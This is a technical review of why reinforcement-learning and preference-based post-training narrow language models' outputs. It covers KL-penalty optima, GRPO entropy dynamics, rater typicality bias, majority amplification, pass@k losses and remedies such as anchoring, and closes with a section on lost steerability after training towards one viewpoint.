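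So the direction of the KL penalty matters when the penalty is weak. Users will sometimes see an answer that appears once in 200 samples, but never one that appears once in 10^43. This fits a result in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), where reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. The paper suggests this was because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful for the task. The later conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists the type of penalty among the factors that determine the solution, along with the reward, the reference model and β. It still concludes that both directions tend to concentrate probability on a single high-reward region under common settings.

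Some developers may have used the forward version by accident. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO's penalty may have estimated the forward divergence, although its designers intended the reverse one.

### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

Because the factor exp(R(y)/β) is always positive, π* gives some probability to every answer that the reference model does. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prove this for a system in which one model writes subtly wrong reasoning steps and another learns to detect them. They present the result as a guarantee against mode collapse, since the model that writes the errors can never put all its probability on one of them.

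The proof rules out only a probability of exactly zero. In the example with a ratio of e^100, the losing answer has a probability of about 4 × 10^−44. A program that drew a trillion answers a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly never produce it. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers as the penalty's coefficient approaches zero.

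Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group a model's attempts into strategies, meaning sets of attempts that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that, for any share of the probability below 100%, such as 99%, the best strategy receives at least that share if its lead in reward is large enough relative to β. This holds even when the reference model gives some probability to every strategy. The theorem also covers penalties based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL.

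A small lead can be enough. If two strategies start with equal probability under a KL penalty, the better one gets 99% of the probability once the reward gap divided by β exceeds about 4.6, which at β = 0.01 is a gap of 0.046. The theorem does not apply to exact ties. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO runs with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty also collapsed, but "collapse" there means a sudden drop in accuracy late in training, which is more drastic than a loss of variety.

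### Expected return and the answers already ahead

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes mode collapse to expected reward itself, with or without a penalty. Expected reward is the sum of p_i · r_i over all outcomes, so each outcome's reward is multiplied by the probability the model assigns to it.

To isolate the effect, they analyse a very simple learner. It picks one of several outcomes, has one adjustable logit for each, and follows the gradient of expected reward in a smooth path. Each logit then rises at the rate p_i · a_i, where the advantage a_i is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. The ratio between two outcomes therefore changes as follows:

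d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the likelier one pulls ahead, and its larger probability then makes its next update larger still.

In the earlier example, two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 2%, and a wrong answer has 68%. The average reward is 0.32, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.68, but the more common one gets an update 15 times as large. According to the equation, by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the ratio between the correct answers has grown from 15 to about 200, and the rarer one has dropped from 2% to 0.5%. Under the KL-regularised optimum, it would have risen to 6%.

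These results are compatible because GX-Chen and colleagues calculate where training with a penalty should end, while Sinha and colleagues follow the path that training takes without one. With no penalty, any mixture of the two correct answers earns the same expected reward, so the path determines which mixture the model ends up with.

Sinha and colleagues' claim that the objective makes collapse unavoidable is therefore too strong. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the ratios do not change. They also state that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective and adds its own term to the gradient. The optimum of the penalised objective preserves the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded answers. A more plausible worry is that, with a very small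 β, the penalty is too weak to make much difference within a normal training run.

An experiment on a small grid shows the same effect in a learner that takes several steps. The learner moves to one of two end points with equal rewards. Thirty-five routes lead to A and seven lead to B. Trained with GRPO, the learner reached both end points early on but ended up going to A nearly every time, despite a bonus for varied behaviour. Choosing evenly among all 42 routes would send it to A 83% of the time, so the number of routes explains why A was more common but not why the learner almost stopped going to B. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the learner kept going to both end points. In a language model, an opinion with many natural phrasings may have a similar advantage over one with few.

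### Raters' liking for familiar text

Human raters often prefer one good answer to another, whereas a checker that only marks answers right or wrong scores them equally. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that these preferences consistently favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. (The title refers to their remedy, a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities.) They draw on older findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to like things they have encountered before and to judge easily processed statements as truer and better.

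They model the reward, leaving aside noise, as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer. The reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, because a model trained on a huge amount of text gives typical text a high probability. The weight α measures how much familiarity influences the raters. In the formula for the best policy, the extra term becomes exp(α · log π_ref(y)/β), which is the same as π_ref(y) to the power α/β. The result is

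π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, only the first factor varies. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6. If the reference model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, raising each to the sixth power and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives about 92% and 8%. Lowering β to 0.05 would give about 99% and 1%. With no typicality bias, the probabilities would stay at 60% and 40%.

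To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated how probable each response was under two base models. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM-4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A typicality advantage of one standard deviation multiplied a response's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

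These values must be converted before they go into the formula, because the regression used the *average* log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06 rather than 6.7.

A small exponent can still matter, because the total probabilities of long texts differ enormously. If one 100-token answer has an average log-probability 0.1 higher per token than another, the measured bias multiplies its relative probability by about 1.8 at β = 0.1 and by about 300 at β = 0.01. The example with answers at 60% and 40% applies better to one-word answers than to essays.

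Responses matched on correctness can still differ in quality. One may be clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model, so part of the measured α could reflect good judgement by the raters. In a further check across four more preference datasets and five base models, the preferred response was also the more probable one in about 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. That check did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

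The evidence that raters favour typical text is fairly good, but how much of mode collapse this explains is uncertain. Biased preference labels cannot explain the variety lost during SFT, which comes before preference training and accounted for most of the loss in the Think line of Olmo 3. Collecting more labels will not remove the bias either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the raters' taste for conventional answers. It also notes that collapse is not universal, since some combinations of model and dataset give output that is more varied than the target.

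### How pooled labels enlarge a majority

Preference datasets usually pool the judgements of many people, and the reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. If a share p of raters prefers y₁ to y₂, the fitted reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what this does to the best policy. In terms of the ratio between two answers, their result is

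π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the reference model has no preference between the two answers and β is 1, the model gives them in the same proportions as the raters' votes. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises those odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the model then gives the majority's answer.

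| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With an 80% majority and a β of 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10 to 1, so the minority's answer appears about once in a million samples. A plurality can grow in the same way. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the rewards match those shares and the reference model is neutral, a model trained with a β of 0.1 chooses the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

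Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this because a single coefficient, β, controls two separate effects. The penalty is equivalent to a bonus for entropy plus a penalty for answers that are improbable under the reference model, and β sets the strength of both. A developer who lowers β to let the model depart further from its reference therefore also lowers the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues propose giving each part its own coefficient. Removing the KL penalty altogether makes things worse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) includes a theorem that, without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the single highest-reward answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes the same point with a split of 51% to 49%, in which the 49% would get no representation.

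The same arithmetic applies to choices unrelated to public opinion. For example, Slocum and colleagues expect the trained model to use one of two synonyms nearly every time, even when people have no strong preference between them. According to the formula, an exact tie would remain a tie, but at β = 0.01 a split of 52% to 48% would become more than 99.9% to less than 0.1%.

Problem-solving can suffer too. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical methods and 40% use coordinates, but one hard problem can be solved only with coordinates. A model that used coordinates 40% of the time would almost certainly try them within 16 attempts. At β = 0.1, with a neutral reference model, it would use them in 1.7% of attempts, so a set of 16 attempts would include a coordinate approach only about a quarter of the time.

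Enlarging a majority is the right thing to do when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes, since it filters out errors as a vote does. In HH-RLHF, the dataset Slocum and colleagues used for training, raters disagree 37% of the time, and other researchers attribute much of this to random noise. That may be why Slocum and colleagues' method worked best at a setting between ordinary preference training and full proportionality. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* recommends proportionality only for prompts with no single correct answer. Pooled labels do not show which prompts these are, because a 60% to 40% split produces the same reward gap whether the 40% misread the question or hold a different view.

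## How reinforcement learning on a model's own samples narrows it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with an automatic checker rather than by raters' preferences or majority votes. Models trained this way still narrow, because they learn only from answers they produce, and each update changes which answers they produce next.

### One turn of the loop

With GRPO, the most common algorithm in the experiments on this subject, one turn has four steps.

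1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. An update pushes up the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and pushes down the tokens in the rest. The updated model then writes the next group.

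If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If seven are correct, each of them gets about +0.4 and the wrong one about −2.6. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* that every token in an answer shares the same advantage, whether or not it affected the result.

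Training strongly reinforces a rare correct solution, but only when the model samples it. A correct solution with a probability of 30% appears in about 94% of groups of eight samples, while one with a probability of 2% appears in about 15%. When a group contains the common solution but not the rare one, the update reinforces the common solution and is likely to make the rare one even less probable.

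### Why entropy falls

Rewarding a token can narrow or widen the distribution, depending on the token's probability. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a small increase in one token's score lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy in natural units, and raises entropy if it is below. For the four continuations of "So long and thanks for", H is 1.21 and the threshold is about 0.30. Rewarding "all" (0.44) or "the" (0.33) therefore lowers entropy, while rewarding "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08) raises it.

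Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describe the overall effect as a covariance. Entropy falls when the tokens that the model already favours also tend to have the higher advantages. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a compact version for one position in a text:

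change in H ∝ − E[A(a) · L(a) · π(a)]

The average is over tokens a drawn from the policy. A(a) is the token's advantage, L(a) is its log-probability minus the average log-probability, and π(a) is its probability. The formula is an approximation for small steps and assumes that updates to different tokens do not interfere.

Entropy therefore tends to fall when training reinforces a likely token or discourages an unlikely one, and to rise when training does the reverse. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. They take this as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated, since its more likely choices are usually the better ones. So a model can narrow quickly because its first guesses are good, and much of the early narrowing may be healthy.

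Tests of the covariance formula disagree. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy, and suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in practice. The length of the interval may also matter, because the covariance and the entropy change both fluctuate from step to step, and some of that noise would cancel over the steps between checkpoints.

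Clipping, which GRPO and related algorithms use, also affects entropy. It stops an update from pushing a token's probability too far above or below its earlier value. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 50% can reach 60%, but a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit raises it. This happened even with random rewards, so entropy can change without the model learning anything about correct answers.

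Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits is a subtler cause. On average, rounding makes probabilities appear to have risen more, or fallen less, than they have. Training then reaches the limit on increases too early and the limit on decreases too late, which favours a fall in entropy. Their corrections for numerical precision were enough to reach 79%, a record when they published, on the standard test of AppWorld, a benchmark of agent tasks in simulated apps.

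Lower entropy can make a model more likely to complete a correct solution, but it can also make the model less likely to recover from a mistake. Yeo and colleagues took correct and incorrect solutions to 20 moderately hard mathematics problems, cut each one off just before a stretch of high or low entropy, and had the model continue from there 64 times. When Qwen3-4B-Base continued incorrect solutions, it reached the right answer in 16.3% of continuations from high-entropy points and 7.0% from low-entropy points. When it continued correct solutions, it reached the right answer again in 39.0% of continuations from high-entropy points and 57.8% from low-entropy points.

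### A fitted link between entropy and reward

Cui and colleagues tracked entropy and accuracy while training 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They used no KL penalty or other control on entropy. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

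They found that one curve fitted the relationship in all their experiments:

R = −a · e^H + b

R is the score on validation problems, H is the average entropy per token on training problems, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. When H reaches zero, the formula gives a maximum score of b − a. Equal drops in H add less to the score as H gets smaller. A fall from 1.0 to 0.9 adds about 0.26a, while a fall from 0.1 to 0 adds about 0.11a.

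According to a 2025 blog post with the same title as the paper, constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 steps with about 1% error. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same exponential form, but only by assuming, among other things, that the fully trained model's average reward is 1 and that the learning rate follows a particular schedule.

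A close fit does not show that losing entropy *causes* the improvement. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so some smooth curve was likely to connect them. Changing the training method gives better evidence. When Cui and colleagues penalized only the tokens with the highest covariance, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than GRPO's at the point where GRPO levelled off. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary published with the training software, reports that the average score over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The maximum score in the formula is therefore a limit of the unmodified training method, which a different method can exceed.

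Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, reports that the entropy of a small agent that answers questions by searching fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent's attempts at each question became alike and earned similar rewards, which left almost no advantage to learn from. Progress stalled, but the run didn't crash and still appeared to be working.

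This is one practitioner's account of a single run, and a later version of the same agent shows that learning can continue while entropy falls. After a change to the update rule, entropy fell slowly from about 0.73 towards 0.64. Between steps 500 and 750, the agent's accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Average entropy per token cannot show which solutions a model has lost. For problems with a checker, pass@k gives a more direct answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

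pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. For a single problem, a higher p raises pass@k at every k. So training can raise the average pass@1 while lowering the average pass@256 only if it raises p on some problems and lowers it on others. The table shows an invented benchmark with two problems.

| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
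|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 95% | 0.05% | 47.5% | 56% |

The trained model does much better on a single attempt. But the base model almost always solves problem B within 256 attempts, while the trained model does so only 12% of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in mathematics, code and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO. The trained models solved more problems with one or a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts.

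A model with many attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On similarly hard problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the base model had a correct chain for five of the six problems they could judge. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that luck explains the whole result.

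Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions easier to sample without adding new kinds of reasoning. They measured how probable the trained models' reasoning was under the base models and found that the base models could already produce it. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, extended the range of problems a model could solve, which suggests that the limit comes from learning only from its own attempts.

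The reversal does not always appear. Yeo and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after GRPO with 32 attempts per problem. The share of problems solved fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024, but rose from 30.0% to 36.7% on AIME 2025 and from 23.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2026. Each competition has 30 problems, so a change of ten points is only three problems. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the share fell on four of six benchmarks. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal losses that appear only at larger k.

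### Overtraining on problems already solved

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that pass@k often falls at large k, but dispute that this means RLVR teaches nothing new. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty.

Yuan and colleagues argue that once a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, further training on that problem has almost no room to improve pass@256. The simplest estimate of p is then 1/8, so pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is less than 1 by only 1.4 × 10^−15. Further training can make success more reliable, but it also keeps sharpening the model, which can harm performance on other problems. They call such updates overtraining and find that most updates in ordinary RLVR are of this kind.

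One success in eight is weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because the true p may be well below 1/8. At p = 0.5%, about 4% of groups contain at least one success, but pass@256 is only 72%. When Yuan and colleagues allow for this uncertainty, the expected benefit of raising p is still about 32 times greater for a problem with no successes than for a problem with one. A group with no successes also does not prove that a problem is unsolved, since the model fails all eight attempts 87% of the time on a problem with a pass@256 of 99%.

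In their main experiment, the model's single-attempt accuracy on validation problems levelled off at about 72% after epoch 5, while its success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%. After that point, the losses continued with almost no offsetting gain on the average of two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
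| After epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

About half of the fall in pass@256 came in the first five epochs, when pass@1 was improving quickly. Stopping early would therefore avoid only part of the loss.

Yuan and colleagues then counted the problems that the model gained and lost. On three held-out benchmarks with 976 problems in total, the base model solved 711 problems at least once in 256 attempts and failed the other 265 every time. After 20 epochs, the trained model solved 38 of those 265 at least once, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711.

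Some of these changes are noise, because a model with a tiny chance of success may get one correct answer in one test and none in the next. A change from zero correct answers to five is less likely to be noise, since it would happen only about 3% of the time if the model's chance of success had not changed. Only 3 of the 38 gains had five or more correct answers, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. The evidence that training loses solutions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it finds new ones.

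A second experiment better supports the claim that RLVR can extend what a model solves. Yuan and colleagues restricted updates to problems with a chosen number of successes in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates could lower pass@256, and the losses grew with the success rate.

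The model in this experiment could still learn from a group of eight failures, because each wrong answer received a reward of −1 and the group's average was not subtracted. GRPO does subtract the average, which gives all eight an advantage of zero. Here, every failure lowered the probability of the mistake and left more for other answers, some of which may be correct, but this probability does not spread evenly. Yeo and colleagues prove that, for a single update at one position, penalising a token never raises the entropy among the remaining tokens, because the ones that were already likely benefit most.

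These results show that a falling average can hide gains, but they do not settle the dispute with Yue and colleagues, who hold that RLVR mainly reweights existing solutions. If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is p = 0.1%, it will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. A "newly solvable" problem may therefore be one whose rare solution has become common enough to find, which would be consistent with that view.

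Yuan and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that gives most weight to problems the model solves at most once in eight attempts, and ignores those it solves four or more times. Of the four methods they compared, only this one matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. It was somewhat less accurate on single attempts. On OlympiadBench, for example, it scored 37.1% at pass@1, against 39.6% for GRPO. The comparison used one run per method, one training set and one 7-billion-parameter model.

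Part of the rise in pass@1 may also have little to do with reasoning. When the researchers accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, not just in the expected place, the base model's scores improved on every benchmark. Early on, then, RLVR partly teaches the model how to present an answer to the checker.

### Rare correct answers that training misses

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to "boundary" prompts, which the base model can solve but seldom does. A prompt counts as boundary if the base model's success rate is below 10% on one attempt and above 40% within 256 attempts, which means its chance of success per attempt is between about 0.2% and 10%.

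If a correct mode has a probability of 1%, someone who draws 256 answers has about a 92% chance of finding it. But a training group has only eight answers, so 92.3% of groups don't include it (0.99^8 = 0.923). Even a correct mode with a probability of 5% is absent from 66% of groups.

When all eight answers in a group are wrong, GRPO makes no direct update from them, so training does not reward the mistake. Zhou argues that the harm comes from successful updates on easier prompts, which change the weights shared by all prompts and make the model more confident in general. The occasional update on the boundary prompt itself may come too late to counter this, and the rare solution can become too unlikely to sample. The exact KL-regularised optimum would have made that solution *more* likely, so the loss comes from training on small samples.

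A simplified example shows why the same sharpening helps on easy prompts. Suppose training makes the model always sample from its correct mode or always from its wrong one. If the base model is right 70% of the time and training settles on the correct mode, pass@1 rises by 30 points and pass@256 stays at nearly 100%. If the base model is right 1% of the time and training settles on the wrong mode, pass@1 falls by one point and pass@256 falls from 92% to zero. Averaged over many prompts, pass@1 can therefore rise substantially while pass@256 falls.

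In the remedy that Zhou tested, the frozen base model attempts each prompt eight times before any training on that prompt. If at least one attempt succeeds, the prompt gets ordinary GRPO training. If none does, the prompt gets only a KL penalty that holds the trained model close to the base model's distribution. About 70% of prompts got only the penalty.

With Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the averages over three training runs were as follows.

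| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy kept on boundary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 100% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 19% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% | 71% |

In a separate study of 3,000 prompts, the model trained with GRPO no longer solved 654 boundary prompts that the base model had solved. With anchoring, that number fell to 91. The paper also reports only 201 lost prompts under GRPO across all levels of difficulty. That total is smaller than the count for boundary prompts alone, so the two counts must come from different sets of prompts, or one is wrong. The benchmark scores do not depend on either count.

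On MATH500, an easier test, GRPO raised pass@1 from 34.5% to 74.1%, and pass@256 rose slightly, from 96.2% to 97.2%. This result is expected under this account for a test with few boundary prompts.

Zhou also compared anchoring with simpler ways of limiting training on Omni-MATH. Each row comes from one run.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary prompts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
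| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% | −39 |
| KL penalty on every prompt | 23.8% | 70.3% | −18 |
| Bonus for entropy on every prompt | 22.9% | 70.8% | −13 |
| Anchoring a random 70% of prompts | 22.4% | 69.7% | −24 |
| Dropping prompts with no base success | 26.7% | 70.5% | −12 |
| Stopping at step 300 instead of 1,000 | 25.0% | 70.2% | −16 |
| Anchoring prompts with no base success | 28.8% | 73.2% | +2 |

Uniform limits on the whole model protected some boundary prompts but reduced single-attempt accuracy. Stopping at step 300 gave the same pass@1 as the full run and a higher pass@256, which agrees with the overtraining study's finding that late training adds little and loses solutions. Each alternative was tested at only one setting, so tuning might improve the results.

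Dropping the difficult prompts brought part of the benefit, so training on them causes some of the damage. It is less clear why anchoring also gave a higher pass@1 than dropping them, since correct answers to anchored prompts earn no reward. Zhou's account explains the preserved solutions better than it explains the extra accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues concentrate training on prompts with no successes, while Zhou withholds reward training from them, but both methods can reduce the same harm. Yuan's method stops training on easy problems, so there is less sharpening to spread. It also penalizes wrong answers in groups where every answer fails, which GRPO does not. Zhou's method continues to sharpen the model on easy problems, but the anchor limits the effect on difficult ones. The studies used different base models and training sets, so their scores can't be used to determine which approach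 is better.

Anchoring has to begin before a solution disappears, because the penalty uses answers sampled from the current model and cannot directly restore a solution that the model no longer samples. It also does not add solutions that the base model lacked. On prompts that the base model could not solve, the number of different correct answers stayed at about 0.1 per prompt with either method.

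### Whether low entropy limits later training

If narrowing removes the alternatives that reinforcement learning needs, a low-entropy checkpoint should gain less from later training. The most direct evidence comes from Petrenko and colleagues, who report that models trained with controls on entropy "retain their trainability" when they later learn in new environments. But they compared training methods, which may also change models in ways other than entropy.

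Within a single stage of training, when the model loses entropy seems to matter. Petrenko and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B did much worse on AppWorld under algorithms that lost entropy early than under those that kept it steady. When entropy followed a similar course for most of training and differed only in the last steps, accuracy was largely unaffected. This makes sense if entropy helps mainly by giving the model varied attempts to learn from, because variety lost at the end of a run has little time to affect that run. The late loss may still affect the next run, which final accuracy does not measure.

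They also found that a checkpoint's accuracy rose with the total entropy accumulated up to that point in training. That correlation is weaker evidence, because the total grows with every step and accuracy usually does too.

A targeted intervention supports the same idea. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a small bonus for entropy at uncertain decision points and a penalty when entropy there fell too far below its starting level. This raised the average majority-vote score on five mathematics benchmarks from 35.5 under GRPO to 41.6. Without the penalty, the score was 38.8. These gains came within one training run, so they do not show how well the resulting models would learn a second task.

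A cleaner test would start from two checkpoints with equal accuracy but different entropy and train both identically on a new task. The closest evidence on individual answers is the experiment by Clay and colleagues in which partial credit failed to bring back a correct answer that earlier training had suppressed. This suggests that later training has a limited ability to recover solutions that have almost vanished, but a checkpoint with low average entropy may still have the particular alternatives its next task requires.

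## How a model stops responding to instructions and inputs

The simplest way to get an answer that a model no longer gives by default is to ask for it. If this works, the user only has to write one extra sentence to get around a narrow default, but if it fails, the user can no longer get that answer, even if it is still represented somewhere in the model's weights.

Researchers have tested whether a model responds to instructions by changing the instruction and checking whether the answer changes to match. Sampling many answers to one prompt cannot show this, because the prompt stays the same. Researchers have also changed the problem itself to check whether a model's reasoning still depends on it.

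### Training towards one side of a question

Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one viewpoint and then asked them for the opposite one. They call it "default collapse" when a model's default answers narrow, and "steerability loss" when the model responds less to instructions.

Their questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that each offer two reasonable actions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question belongs to one of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individual choice versus loyalty to a group, or comfort with uncertainty versus a preference for clear plans. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

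For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, or pole, making twelve runs. The training questions were all multiple choice, and in the basic setup the preferred action was always the one at the chosen pole. The researchers applied SFT to Llama-3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4, RLHF to Llama-3.1, and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini. For three tests, they held out every question about work and family and a third of the questions on other topics.

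- The default test gives the question and mentions no viewpoint.
- The steering test describes one pole as a principle and orders the model to follow it without exception, even against its own preference.
- The recognition test describes the same principle but asks only which action fits it better.

In the steering and recognition tests, a model passes a question only if it picks the matching action for *both* poles. A model that guessed at random would pass about 25% of questions, and one that always picked the same action would pass none.

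The results for Llama-3.1 with SFT were as follows. The last row belongs to a later experiment on recognition.

| Stage | Default favours the trained pole | Passes steering | Passes recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT towards one pole | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The default starts at 50% because the figure averages pairs of runs that train the same model in opposite directions.

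Steerability fell early and was down to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. Llama began with a clear leaning in five of the six dimensions, and in those five its steerability fell faster when training opposed that leaning.

The models had also learned a general preference, not just a set of answers. On questions about work and family, which the training never covered, the final models chose the trained pole by default 99% of the time and passed the steering test on about 1% of questions.

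### A strong default does not require the loss

The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini most clearly separate a shift in the model's default from a loss of responsiveness. The default moved almost completely to the trained pole at every strength of the KL penalty (β). But the model still passed the steering and recognition tests on more than 80% of questions with β at 2, compared with fewer than 25% with β at 0.05. At least in this setting, a developer can give a model a firm default that users can still change.

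The results for RLHF on Llama-3.1 were messier. Weakening the penalty from β = 0.2 to β = 0.05 raised the share of defaults at the trained pole from 52% to 69%. At β = 0.02 and below, the share was between 86% and 96%. Steerability declined during training at every β, and faster when the penalty was weaker.

These RLHF figures need some caution because the tests compare the probabilities of the answer letters A and B, and at β = 0.1 the final models put only 13% of their probability on those two letters. The tests were therefore comparing two unlikely tokens. Training had compared the two actions only with each other, so the objective did not stop probability from moving to other text. The SFT result is more secure because in six of the twelve runs the final model still gave the letters at least 80% of its probability, and steerability in those runs was no higher than 0.9%.

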